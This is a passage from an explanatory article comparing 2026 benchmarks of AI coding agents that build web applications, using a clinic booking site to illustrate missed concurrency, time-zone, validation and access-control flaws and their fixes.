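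The correlation doesn't establish that agents in general would do better if told to test more. With 16 models, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.9. More importantly, a capable model may both test more and build better, and a weak one might open the browser, look at a broken page and not recognise the problem. Every model had also already received an emphatic instruction to test before submitting. Only experiments that impose testing on the same model can separate these explanations.

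### ViBench and the second request

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) comes from Replit, which sells an app builder, and Georgian, an investment firm with a stake in Replit. Its tasks are based on 15 applications that Replit's users had built. The researchers rewrote each one as a plain-language requirements document, with no technical constraints, and wrote test plans that follow a user through the finished product.

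Their automated tester agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps, compared with 86% for *Vibe Code Bench*. This may be partly because the tester writes and runs small pieces of browser code as it explores. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, says this lets it handle awkward cases such as uploading files or simulating a lost connection. However, the two studies used different applications, and some applications are easier to mark than others.

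Zhong and colleagues count a result as a success only if it is completely correct on the first try, which is closer to what the clinic's owner would mean by "it works". Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%. None of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got above 12%, although some do well on standard bug-fixing tests.

Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.5 86.5% when building 24 applications from scratch. The scores appear to have nearly doubled in a few months, and much of that rise is surely real, because scores on *Vibe Code Bench* rose too. But the earlier figures included tasks that added features to existing applications, and the set of applications has changed. A single attempt at each of the 24 applications also couldn't produce 87.8%, since 21 successes give 87.5% and 22 give 91.7%. The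 newer figure must include repeated runs or count something smaller than a whole application.

GPT-5.5 also scored only 70% on *Vibe Code Bench*, where an application gets credit for each workflow separately. Getting everything right is normally harder than getting most things right, so *ViBench*'s tasks are probably easier or its test plans less demanding. Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week to check changes to its own product, according to Vaezipoor. That is a sensible use, but it is also a reason to prefer scores from tests that a vendor doesn't use to guide its product development.

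*ViBench*'s most useful result is about changing an application after the first version is built. Suppose the clinic's site is live and the owner now wants text reminders and a second doctor. Zhong and colleagues tested two versions of this situation. In one, the agent added a feature to a stable reference application. This was easier than building from nothing, seemingly because a sound codebase settles more questions than it raises. The result is a little surprising, since Vaezipoor considers adding features inherently harder because the agent has to understand the existing code first.

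In the other version, the agent extended an application it had built itself. Seven of the nine models did worse there than on the reference code, and complete failures became much more common. Any flaws in the first feature carry over to the second. Krishnan saw the same thing within single builds, where an early choice of libraries or folder structure could make a good result unlikely hours later. Stronger models detected the problems and recovered, while weaker ones let the errors pile up or deleted everything and started again.

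A vibe coder is nearly always in this second situation, since the only code available is what the agent wrote earlier. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable on four ordinary applications, such as a speaker schedule and a shop with promotional codes. Each system built all four from the same prompts, in four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to an existing feature. The researchers compared the results with expectations they had written down beforehand and found 23 distinct failures. Every system had at least one, and so did every application.

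Longer sequences are harder still. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent has to extend its own earlier program to meet new requirements. The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. By the strictest measure, a checkpoint counts as solved only if all the earlier ones are solved too. GPT-6 Astra has the best result on this measure, with 32 checkpoints solved (16.33%).

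| Model | *Vibe Code Bench*, 90% rule | *SlopCode Bench*, strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 16.3% |

The first column rises by 28 points and the second by five. These problems are command-line tools and server programs with no pages, and their tests check edge cases that a person clicking through an application would seldom reach. GPT-6 Astra passes the core tests at 69% of checkpoints, so its programs mostly do their main job. It fails on details, and each failure stays in the code when the next requirement arrives. The strict count is harsh, but an owner who keeps the same application for three years will run into similar problems.

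### What the description already settles

In the missing-feature errors above, the agent did not do what the description says. Real applications also fail because the description leaves something out, and these benchmarks largely exclude that case by design. The product managers made sure that every feature a workflow tests is in the text or follows clearly from it. Krishnan hopes that a perfect score would mean anyone could have a team of software engineers at a fraction of the usual cost, but the Zeeter description already contains the decisions about who may see, edit and delete what. A clinic owner who types "let patients book online" has made none of those decisions, so it would be unfair to mark the agent down for guessing them wrong.

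*Vibe Code Bench* and *App-Bench* also forbid the agent to ask the user questions. This keeps the test fair between models but removes one of the most useful things a hired developer does in the first week. Real users answer questions, complain and change their minds. Islam, Ali and colleagues criticise existing tests for relying on single, perfectly worded requests, and their *VibeSWEBench* covers feedback and recovery from mistakes. *SWE-WebDevBench*, by Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi, evaluates app builders as if they were software agencies, including whether they understand what a business needs. Replit has found that good results in controlled tests don't guarantee good results with customers. According to ZenML, some changes to Replit's agent looked promising in such tests but made things worse for real users, so Replit now tries most changes on a share of its users first.

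The workflows test security only where a rule is visible on the page. One Zeeter workflow is meant to check that members can edit and delete only their own posts, but in its eight steps a member creates, edits and deletes their own post and never tries to edit anyone else's. Another workflow checks that a guest can't like, comment or follow, but only through the page, so an application would pass even if its server accepted the same requests sent directly. An application could therefore get full marks while letting any member delete every post on the site.

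The tests also leave out load, for a similar reason. A single browser agent works through each workflow, signing out of one account before signing in to the next, so two patients never press the same 10:00 slot in the same second. The description of Zeeter requires all the main workflows to fit into one browser session. Tran and colleagues also test only one combination of front end and back end, and only on computer screens, so a clinic whose patients mostly book on their phones would learn little from the score about how its pages look to them. *App-Bench*'s reviewers did check this and found that almost none of the applications had a layout that suited a phone, though the written descriptions hadn't asked for one.

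## Simultaneous requests, time rules and invalid input

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when several people use an application at once, which *Vibe Code Bench* does not test. It also tested whether an application handles clocks and dates correctly and whether it refuses requests that make no sense. A person clicking through a site would probably miss faults of these two kinds. The researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

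### Twelve business products from an empty folder

The agents had to build copies of well-known products. The twelve tasks cover Calendly (appointments), Google Docs, HubSpot (customer records), Figma (design), Shopify (online shops), Notion (notes and databases), Linear (project tracking), Zapier (automation between applications), Tableau (charts), Zendesk (customer support) and two staff-leave workflows from Rippling. An agent received an empty workspace and a specification that fixed the API in detail but left the code design open.

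Building software from scratch is harder for an agent than editing an existing codebase, because the existing code already contains decisions about time zones, duplicate records and error messages.

Every specification includes one deliberately difficult capability. In the Calendly task, the application must offer slots that are correct across time zones and clock changes, and must never double-book. In the Shopify task, the stock count must stay correct when several shoppers pay at once. The specifications therefore gave the agents these rules, which many real requests would leave out.

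Each product has between 39 and 187 hidden server tests, which send requests straight to the back end. A separate agent then opens the application in a browser and tries to complete a list of user journeys. The server tests and the browser check count equally. Full marks are possible, because a task could enter the benchmark only after a reference solution written by experts passed everything in three grading runs. Eight models each attempted every product three times in the same harness, for 288 builds in total.

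| Model | Overall | Server tests | Interface tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

The scores are shares of behaviour that worked, so an application can score 74% and still sell the same item twice.

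The server tests and the interface checks catch different faults. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot passed about 85% of the server tests but 14% of the interface checks, because much of the customer-record logic worked but no page led to it. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Mercor extended, describes a chat application that passed its server checks although new users could not get past the registration window. An owner would notice either problem at once. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to fail in the opposite way, and some of its workflows appeared to succeed on the page when the server had saved the wrong thing or nothing. It came first overall only because of its interface score. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 all failed fewer of the server checks on simultaneous requests, time and invalid input.

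Chauhan and colleagues also pooled the results of all eight models by type of check.

| Type of check | Share passed |
|---|---|
| Authentication | 79% |
| Validation (refusing bad input) | 63% |
| CRUD | 53% |
| Concurrency (simultaneous or repeated requests) | 50% |
| Time logic | 43% |
| Interface | 32% |

The pooled interface rate does not match the average of the eight models' interface scores, which is 47%. It must count or weight the checks differently, so it is safer to use the scores for each model.

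### Two patients, one slot

Suppose Ana and another patient, Ben, both see that 10:00 on 14 May is free and press "Book" at almost the same moment. The obvious code checks for an existing appointment at 10:00 and, if there is none, writes a new row. The server runs that code for both requests at once.

| Step | Ana's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for a 10:00 appointment, finds none | |
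| 2 | | Looks for a 10:00 appointment, finds none |
| 3 | Writes Ana's appointment | |
| 4 | | Writes Ben's appointment |

If two patients request the same 10:00 appointment at the same moment, both may get a confirmation. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the steps run. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, 16 of the 24 Calendly builds (eight models, three attempts each) let two people book the same slot, and 22 of the 24 Shopify builds let two shoppers buy the last unit. Only four of the 24 Figma builds had this type of fault, since people using a design tool rarely compete for the same thing.

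It is not enough to do what many developers would and put the check and the write inside a transaction, a group of database commands that succeed or fail together. According to *Transaction Isolation*, part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, a query at the default setting reads other transactions' changes only if they were saved before the query began. Ben's check runs before Ana's transaction has finished, so it correctly finds the slot empty, but that result is out of date by the time his row goes in.

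The best repair puts the rule in the database. If every appointment starts on the half hour, a uniqueness rule on doctor and start time is enough, because the database then refuses a second row with the same pair. This fails when appointments vary in length, since one from 9:30 to 10:15 overlaps Ana's without sharing her start time. PostgreSQL can instead store each appointment as a range of time, and its *Range Types* documentation uses booking a meeting room as its example. *PostgreSQL specific database constraints*, part of the documentation for the web framework Django, shows the complete rule for room reservations, which is that no two uncancelled reservations may have the same room and overlapping times. The clinic needs only to replace the room with the doctor. When Ben's row arrives, the database rejects it, and the back end has to turn that error into a message that someone has just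 taken the slot.

PostgreSQL also has a stricter setting, called serializable, which guarantees that simultaneous transactions have the same effect as some order of running them one at a time. It cancels one of the two bookings with an error, and the application must rerun that booking from the start. On the second run, Ben's check finds Ana's row. This works for rules that no simple constraint can express, but all code that books appointments must use the setting and handle the retries.

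Clicking through the application would almost never reveal the fault, because the gap between the check and the write usually lasts only a few thousandths of a second. A tester with two browser windows would book 10:00 in one, try to book it again in the other and be correctly refused, because the check works when requests arrive one after another. A better test sends 20 bookings for the same slot straight to the back end at the same moment and confirms that exactly one succeeds.

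People wrote this fault into web applications long before AI did. In *Feral Concurrency Control*, Bailis and colleagues (2015) found it in real Ruby on Rails applications and reproduced it in frameworks for other languages. According to Burke's summary of their survey in *What happens when you create a user in Rails?*, the 67 Rails projects had most of their consistency checks in application code and made little use of transactions or locks. Models trained on public code have presumably seen the unsafe version many times.

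It is less certain whether AI models make concurrency mistakes more often than people do. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) reports that AI-written changes were twice as likely as human-written ones to contain mistakes in concurrency and dependencies, but the article dates from January and covers older models. In *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, Carlsen-Phelan reports 170 concurrency bugs per million lines of GPT-5.5's Java code, with a sevenfold spread between models, and notes that such bugs pass functional tests. Carlsen-Phelan's employer, Sonar, sells tools that look for them.

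#### Telling the model the rule

An obvious remedy is to mention the rule in the request. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose six rules for a university database, such as "an instructor may have at most five advisees", and asked each model to write the database command for one change governed by each rule, five times per rule. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked anything. A model can't fairly be expected to guess the limit of five, but anyone could anticipate the mistake of giving two people the same ID number.

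With all six rules in the prompt, 40 of the 60 trials produced a command that wrote the row only if the rule allowed it. Otherwise the command changed nothing and raised no error, so an application that didn't count the changed rows could wrongly confirm a patient's booking. Another 15 commands checked the rule first and raised an error if it was broken, which is clearer but still open to the race unless the command also takes a suitable lock. Some of them took one, including a command that locked seven of the database's eight tables to add a single row. Four commands had no check, and one response was empty. Only one trial used the serializable setting with retries.

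Kalumin and Deshpande classified the commands by reading them, and the models were writing single commands for a database that lacked the rules. An agent designing a new application could put the rules in the database. Kalumin and Deshpande also recommend this, because the database then enforces the rules however flawed later generated code is.

#### The same request twice

Chauhan and colleagues put repeated requests in the same category. Suppose Ana presses "Pay deposit" as her train enters a tunnel. The clinic's server receives the request and takes the $20, but the reply never reaches her phone, so the phone sends the request again. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* describes a real case of this kind from 1 May 2026.

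In a case described in the 2026 paper, a service accepted a message and started work, but a relay in between reported a failure to the sender. Eight seconds later the sender sent the same message again, which could have started the whole job a second time.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request repeats. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a server that stores each key for a set period, 24 hours by default, and answers a repeat with the result of the first request instead of acting again. For the clinic, Ana's phone would create a key when she presses the button and send the same key with every retry. The table of keys also needs a uniqueness rule, or two copies that arrive together could both pass the check. A tester on a good office connection would never lose a reply, so they would miss the fault.

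### An hour that the clock change removes

When clocks go forward in the United States, 1:59 a.m. is followed by 3:00 a.m. Suppose the clinic adds a night line with half-hour telephone appointments from midnight to 6:00. Simple code that keeps adding 30 minutes to the clock reading would offer appointments at 2:00 and 2:30 on 14 March 2027, though neither time will occur. In 18 of the 24 Calendly builds, the application offered a slot in the missing hour. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to calculating with local clock times without using a time-zone database, which lists every region's clock changes.

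The fix is to count in universal time (UTC), which has no clock changes, and convert to local time only for display. Midnight in New York on that date is 05:00 UTC. Adding half an hour at a time gives 05:30, 06:00, 06:30 and 07:00, which the database converts to 12:30, 1:00, 1:30 and 3:00, so the missing 2:00 and 2:30 slots never appear. That night has 10 slots instead of the usual 12, and the night in November when clocks go back has 14, because 1:00 and 1:30 each occur twice.

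A clinic that opens only during the day can have a milder version of the problem. If its code moves a 10:00 appointment from Saturday to Sunday by adding 24 hours, the appointment ends up at 11:00 on the weekend the clocks go forward.

Models are also unreliable when they do this arithmetic themselves. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests seven models on clock changes, unusual time zones and similar questions. After extra training on such questions, models got 75% to 87% of the synthetic ones right but only 37% to 45% of a separate set called HumanTime-500. Code can look the answer up instead, but the agent has to recognise that a lookup is needed.

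Clicking through the calendar is unlikely to reveal this fault, although it is visible on the page, because the calendar is correct on every day that a tester is likely to open. Even on 14 March, the 2:30 button looks like all the others, and pressing it produces a confirmation. To find the fault, someone has to request the slots for the two days of the year when the clocks change and count them.

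Businesses also set time rules of their own. In the Rippling tasks, staff earn leave at a rate that changes with length of service, and 17 of the 24 builds got the rate slightly wrong at a threshold. The error carried into every later balance, so one mistake could fail several checks. The 43% pass rate for time logic therefore probably overstates the number of separate mistakes. Zendesk's deadlines for answering customers count only business hours, and 15 of the 24 Zendesk builds had faults in time logic.

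### Invalid requests that succeed

The clinic's calendar page lets Ana choose only real dates, but the back end can receive any request, such as "create an appointment, 31 February, 10:00". If the code stores the date as plain text, it may save the row and report success. Ana then has a confirmation, but the appointment won't appear on any receptionist's calendar because the date doesn't exist.

Web servers answer each request with a numeric status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean the sender made a mistake, and those in the 500s mean the server failed. Chauhan and colleagues expect 404 for a record that doesn't exist, 409 for a conflict such as Ben's booking, and 422 for a correctly formed request that breaks a rule. Weak builds returned 200 or 500 instead. Of the 24 Notion builds, 23 accepted a malformed date or an invalid choice from a list.

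The status code matters because other software acts on it. In Desai and colleagues' payments task, the agent's service must resend a notification if the receiver returns a 500 code or doesn't respond, but not if it returns a 400 code. A clinic back end that returns 500 for an impossible date could receive the same invalid request repeatedly. If it returns 200, the sender stops and assumes that the booking exists.

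To fix this, the back end checks each field before it writes anything. The date must exist and be in the future, the time must fall within opening hours, and the doctor must work there. If a check fails, the back end returns a 422 code with the reason. Storing the date in a date column adds a second check, because the database then rejects impossible dates such as 31 February.

A tester can't send the bad request through the page, because the page blocks it. Such requests come from elsewhere, such as a patient's outdated phone application, another company's software, or a curious visitor. Agents can also miss invalid input when they test their own work. Desai and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its own tests produced 34,212 passes and no failures. The run failed the official tests, which included input that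 the interpreter had to reject and that the agent's tests had silently let through.

Chauhan and colleagues also put permission checks in this category. In 18 of the 24 Figma builds, accounts could open other people's private workspaces, a case of broken access control.

### How far the pass rates support the conclusions

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that leading models reliably build standard functions such as login, workspaces and CRUD, but struggle with the logic specific to each product. Their figures support this for login but not for CRUD, which passed only 53% of its checks. That is ten points below validation, which they list as a weakness, and three points above concurrency. For Notion, the CRUD pass rate was 7%. Some of these operations may be harder than the name suggests, because a Notion record can hold many kinds of structured value. Even so, a booking system that created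 and cancelled appointments correctly only about half the time would not be reliable.

The chart accompanying the conclusion exaggerates the contrast. For each product it shows a "basic" bar and a "hard" bar, such as 84% against 33% for Calendly. But these bars are the product's best and worst test groups, so any variation between groups produces a gap. If a product's groups scored anywhere from 40% to 70% by chance, the chart would still show 70% against 40%.

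The worst-scoring group isn't always the difficult capability. HubSpot and Zapier both score 0% on the "hard" bar and 0% on browser tests in the detailed breakdown. Notion's 2% also matches its browser result, while 6% of its validation checks, the supposed difficulty, passed. For these three products, the low scores seem to come from an interface that didn't work. Shopify's 8% matches its concurrency result, so the chart is sound there.

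The pooled rates also combine models with very different failure rates. Across this section's three categories of server check, the four best models failed 719 of 2,880 checks (25%), and the four weakest failed 1,858 of 2,782 (67%). Someone choosing a tool today would be unlikely to pick one of the weakest four.

Each set of 24 builds contains 12 from the four best models and 12 from the others. Of the 24 Shopify builds, 22 oversold, so at least 10 of those failures came from the best models.

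| Fault | Builds with the fault (of 24) | Minimum among the best four models' 12 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Notion: accepts an invalid value | 23 | 11 |
| Shopify: sells the last unit twice | 22 | 10 |
| Calendly: offers a slot in the missing hour | 18 | 6 |
| Calendly: books two people into one slot | 16 | 4 |

Overselling and accepting bad values were therefore nearly universal in August, regardless of model. It is less clear how common double-booking was. The best models may have avoided it in up to two thirds of their attempts.

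The eight models tested do not include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, two stronger models released before the August results. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led another of the company's coding benchmarks by 20 points. Snorkel AI (2026) found in July that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of single attempts at its senior-level engineering tasks, a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8, which implies about 44% for the older model. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, now top the same benchmark on Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Scores on *Vibe Code Bench* have also risen.

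Current models would almost certainly beat 74%, but it is harder to say how much of the gain would come from making fewer of the faults described here, because most of those benchmarks reward features that visibly work. The results on *SlopCode Bench*, whose tests look for edge cases, are discouraging. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 on *Vibe Code Bench*, but its strict score on *SlopCode Bench* was barely higher.

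## Security tests on generated code

A clinic finds out about a double-booking bug when both patients turn up, but a missing permission check can go unnoticed. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups and security companies looked for such hidden flaws in code that AI agents had written.

### A login check without an ownership check

Suppose each confirmation email from the clinic contains a link ending in `/appointments/1041`. When Ana opens hers, the back end runs a function like this:

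```python
def show_appointment(request, number):
    user = user_from_token(request)
    if user is None:
        return error(401)   # not logged in

    appointment = db.fetch("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = ?", number)
    if appointment is None:
        return error(404)   # no such appointment

    return appointment
```

The function uses Ana's token to identify her, refuses anyone who hasn't logged in, and returns row 1041. It never compares the patient on the appointment with the patient who is asking. Ben, who has an account of his own, can change 1041 to 1040 in the address bar and read a stranger's appointment, including the reason for the visit. The corrected function changes one condition:

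```python
    if appointment is None or appointment.patient_id != user.id:
        return error(404)   # no such appointment, or not this patient's
```

The new condition also rejects the request if the appointment belongs to someone else. The response is "not found" in both cases, so Ben can't learn which numbers are in use.

| Request | Faulty code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens her own appointment | Shows it | Shows it |
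| A visitor who hasn't logged in opens it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ana opens a number that doesn't exist | "Not found" | "Not found" |
| Ben opens Ana's appointment | Shows it | "Not found" |

The clinic's owner would probably try the first request, and a careful developer would try the first three. Both versions pass those three tests. They differ only on the fourth request, which nobody makes while using the application as intended.

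The corrected version is still wrong for this clinic, because a receptionist isn't the patient on any appointment and so can't open one. Somebody would report that on the first morning, and an agent could then fix it. People are unlikely to report a rule that lets too many people in, so an owner who corrects an application only in response to complaints will tend to end up with access rules that are too loose.

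Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). It is a form of broken access control and is number 639 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents leave security flaws in code when the request doesn't mention security. The researchers, mostly from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, started from 150 flaws in real software. Of these, 115 come from public records of known vulnerabilities, and five security specialists built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java applications. The researchers have both the faulty code and its repair for every flaw.

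In each task, an agent rewrites faulty code that has been removed from a project. Each of the 150 flaws has a small, medium and large version, which makes 450 tasks. In the small version, the agent fills in the missing functions, typically about 94 lines. In the medium version it writes whole files (480 lines), and in the large version it rebuilds the project or a large part of it (2,480 lines).

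The written request has to describe what the code should do without hinting at the flaw or the repair. An AI model drafted each request from the faulty code, without seeing the repair. A second AI reviewer, which saw the repair, rewrote any sentence that was true of only one version of the code, and the five specialists checked the requests. In the clinic example, a request could state that a patient can open an appointment from the emailed link, which is true of both functions above. It could not state that any logged-in user may open any appointment, because that would require the flaw.

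Two sets of hidden tests then grade the finished code. The functional tests, about 11 per flaw, use the software as intended. The security tests, about seven per flaw, attack the running program. The specialists had to rewrite the tests that came with the public flaws because many only searched the code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The researchers accepted the new tests only if the faulty code passed the functional set and failed the security set, and the repaired code passed both.

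The functional pass rate is the share of all tasks where the code passes the functional tests. The joint pass rate is the share where it passes both sets:

joint pass rate = (tasks that pass the functional tests and the security tests) ÷ (all tasks)

The security tests mean little by themselves, since an empty program resists every attack.

Wu and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each task, at their highest reasoning settings and without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and the other five in Claude Code.

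| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Share of working code that resisted the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those programs had the flaw. Kimi K3 had the highest rate of working code and the lowest rate of code that was both working and secure. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed far more of the functional tests than the others, but its working code was about as likely to be secure as GLM-5.3's. Across these six models, skill at writing working software is a poor predictor of how secure that software will be.

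Success on one version of a task also did not reliably predict success on the others. Fable 5 secured all three versions for only 18 of the 150 flaws, one or two versions for 39, and none for 93.

Larger jobs did not always produce less secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on single functions to 30.7% on whole projects. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code reproduces the original design, including its flaw, while an agent that starts afresh chooses its own checks. They describe the joint rate as flat or rising with size for every model, but in their figures DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0% and two other models' rates fell slightly. The explanation may hold only for the strongest models.

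### Local checks and unstated policies

The results vary widely by type of flaw. The table pools all six models and gives an invented example from the clinic for each type.

| Type of flaw | What it could look like at the clinic | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | A damaged scan makes the program read beyond the end of the image | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | A request for a letter returns some other file from the server | 24.3% |
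| Injection | Text typed into a form runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | An imported settings file makes the server run an attacker's code | 19.0% |
| Access control | Ben opens Ana's appointment | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The server accepts a value it should reject | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An "import from link" button fetches a private address for an outsider | 2.4% |
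| Information exposure | The calendar receives the reason for each visit as well as the time | 0.7% |

Seven of the 150 flaws are the same kind as the clinic's, a missing ownership check. The six models made 126 attempts at these seven. The code worked in 124 attempts and resisted the attacks in 25, so in 99 attempts the agent delivered working software that an outsider could misuse.

Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by where the protection comes from. Some protections are local to the code being written, and a careful programmer includes them out of habit. In one task, the agent had to write a loop that follows references inside an image file. A malicious file may contain an empty list of references, and code that reads the first item anyway will crash. Five of the six models wrote a loop that stops or returns safely when the list is empty. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, did so without discussing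 attackers.

In another test, the agent had to rebuild a service that runs a system command containing values stored by users. If the code joins everything into one line of text, a user can store a folder name that ends in a second command, and the server will run that too. Four models prevented this by passing the values as a list. Fable 5 gave the security reason in a comment, though the request had not mentioned security. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 joined the text, and their code passed the same functional tests but left the server open to this attack.

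Other protections depend on a policy that isn't stated in the request or the surrounding code. One task came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, which fetches model files from an address the user supplies. The address can also point to a file on the server's own disk. The fix allows such reads only from the folder that holds the models. All six models tested wrote code that would read any file, including the server's list of user accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code, but only with files in the permitted folder.

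The second example is syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Its reports include its settings, one of which is a password. The missing code was a nine-line structure holding a key and the password. GLM-5.3 copied the style of the neighbouring settings, so the password appeared in every report. The other five models did the same. The fix is only to mark both fields as private, but the agent has to realise that the password, unlike the neighbouring settings, shouldn't be published.

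The clinic's ownership check belongs to this second group. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether Ben may see Ana's appointment, because that depends on how the clinic works. At a sports club, members might well be allowed to see each other's court bookings, and the same function would be correct there.

The top and bottom of the table fit this account best. All six models scored highest on memory safety and lowest on server-side request forgery and information exposure, where only one of 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks succeeded. The middle of the table fits less well. Loading an imported file safely usually means choosing a different setting in the line the agent is already writing, yet deserialization (19.0%) scored almost the same as access control (18.3%). Within injection, agents blocked operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts but code injection in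 only 4.9%. Familiarity probably matters as well as location, since agents write some safe forms by habit and not others.

The specialists examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from training, including the flaw. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote a check but never called it. Kimi K3 added nothing beyond what the request listed.

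An agent can test its code thoroughly and still miss a security flaw. Kimi K3's task was a service that imports settings from an archive. It wrote its own tests, noticed that a corrupt archive would wrongly count as a success, fixed that and finished with 33 passing checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks succeeded because it used a file loader's default setting, which creates any type of object the uploaded file specifies. None of the 33 checks had used a malicious file. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the loader's safe setting and passed all the functional and security tests.

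### Hard cases and no human baseline

Every task covers a place where a professional once made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured public cases with long fixes in large projects. The joint rate of 25.1% therefore does not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Much of the clinic's application, such as the page layout, has no comparable opportunity for security mistakes. The tasks also include image libraries and developer tools that have little in common with a booking site.

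The security tests look for only one known flaw per task. Code that passes has resisted the attacks the testers tried, but it may contain other flaws.

The benchmark also can't show whether agents are worse than people. The researchers selected only cases where the original human code fails the security tests and the human repair passes them. Wu and colleagues did not make a fair comparison, which would give developers the same requests, also without mentioning security, and count how many of their programs passed the tests.

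Three details of the set-up may have lowered the scores. Anthropic's safety filters stopped some of Fable 5's attempts. The requests did not mention security, and the rate rises when they do or when several models' solutions are combined. Each model ran in only one harness. On an older security benchmark, Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, measured a joint rate for Fable 5 of 29% in the harness Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code.

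Newer models have also replaced the six that Wu and colleagues tested. Scores on that older benchmark give some idea of how much difference this makes.

### Earlier benchmarks and newer models

*BaxBench* (2025) had models write complete back ends, then attacked the running servers with exploits written by security experts. Its 392 tasks cover 28 kinds of application in a range of frameworks. The best model wrote working code for about 60% of the tasks, and the highest rate for code that both worked and withstood the exploits was 35%. Roughly half of the working programs were open to attack. Those models are now very old, and the tasks didn't require an agent to navigate an existing project.

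Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents in existing open-source Python projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests, each for a feature that a person once built with a security flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 in the harness SWE-agent produced working code most often, for 57.0% of requests, but its code was both working and secure for 11.8%. The highest rate for code that was both working and secure was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt already included a light reminder about security.

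One SusVibes task involves the password check in the login code of the web framework Django. Some stored accounts have no usable password, and Sonnet 4's version immediately returned "no" for them. That was correct, but the reply came measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist, so an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames were real. The repaired version does some otherwise unnecessary work first so that all the replies take about the same time. A person testing the login page would see only a refusal in either case.

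Endor Labs has kept running SusVibes on new models. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, April 2026) concluded from the results that agents were getting much better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. That had changed by September, when *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported on newer models. The rows below all use the same harness product, Claude Code.

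| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Share of working code that resisted the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, nearly all the gain was in making the code work. Later models also improved on security, and Fable 5.1's joint rate is more than four times Opus 4.6's. GPT-6 Astra reached 34.1% in Codex. The current models would therefore probably also beat 25.1% on Wu and colleagues' tasks. Haynes says the share of working code that was secure rose from about 30% to about 42% with the latest two models. But Opus 5 had already reached 44%, so the share seems to have levelled off between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

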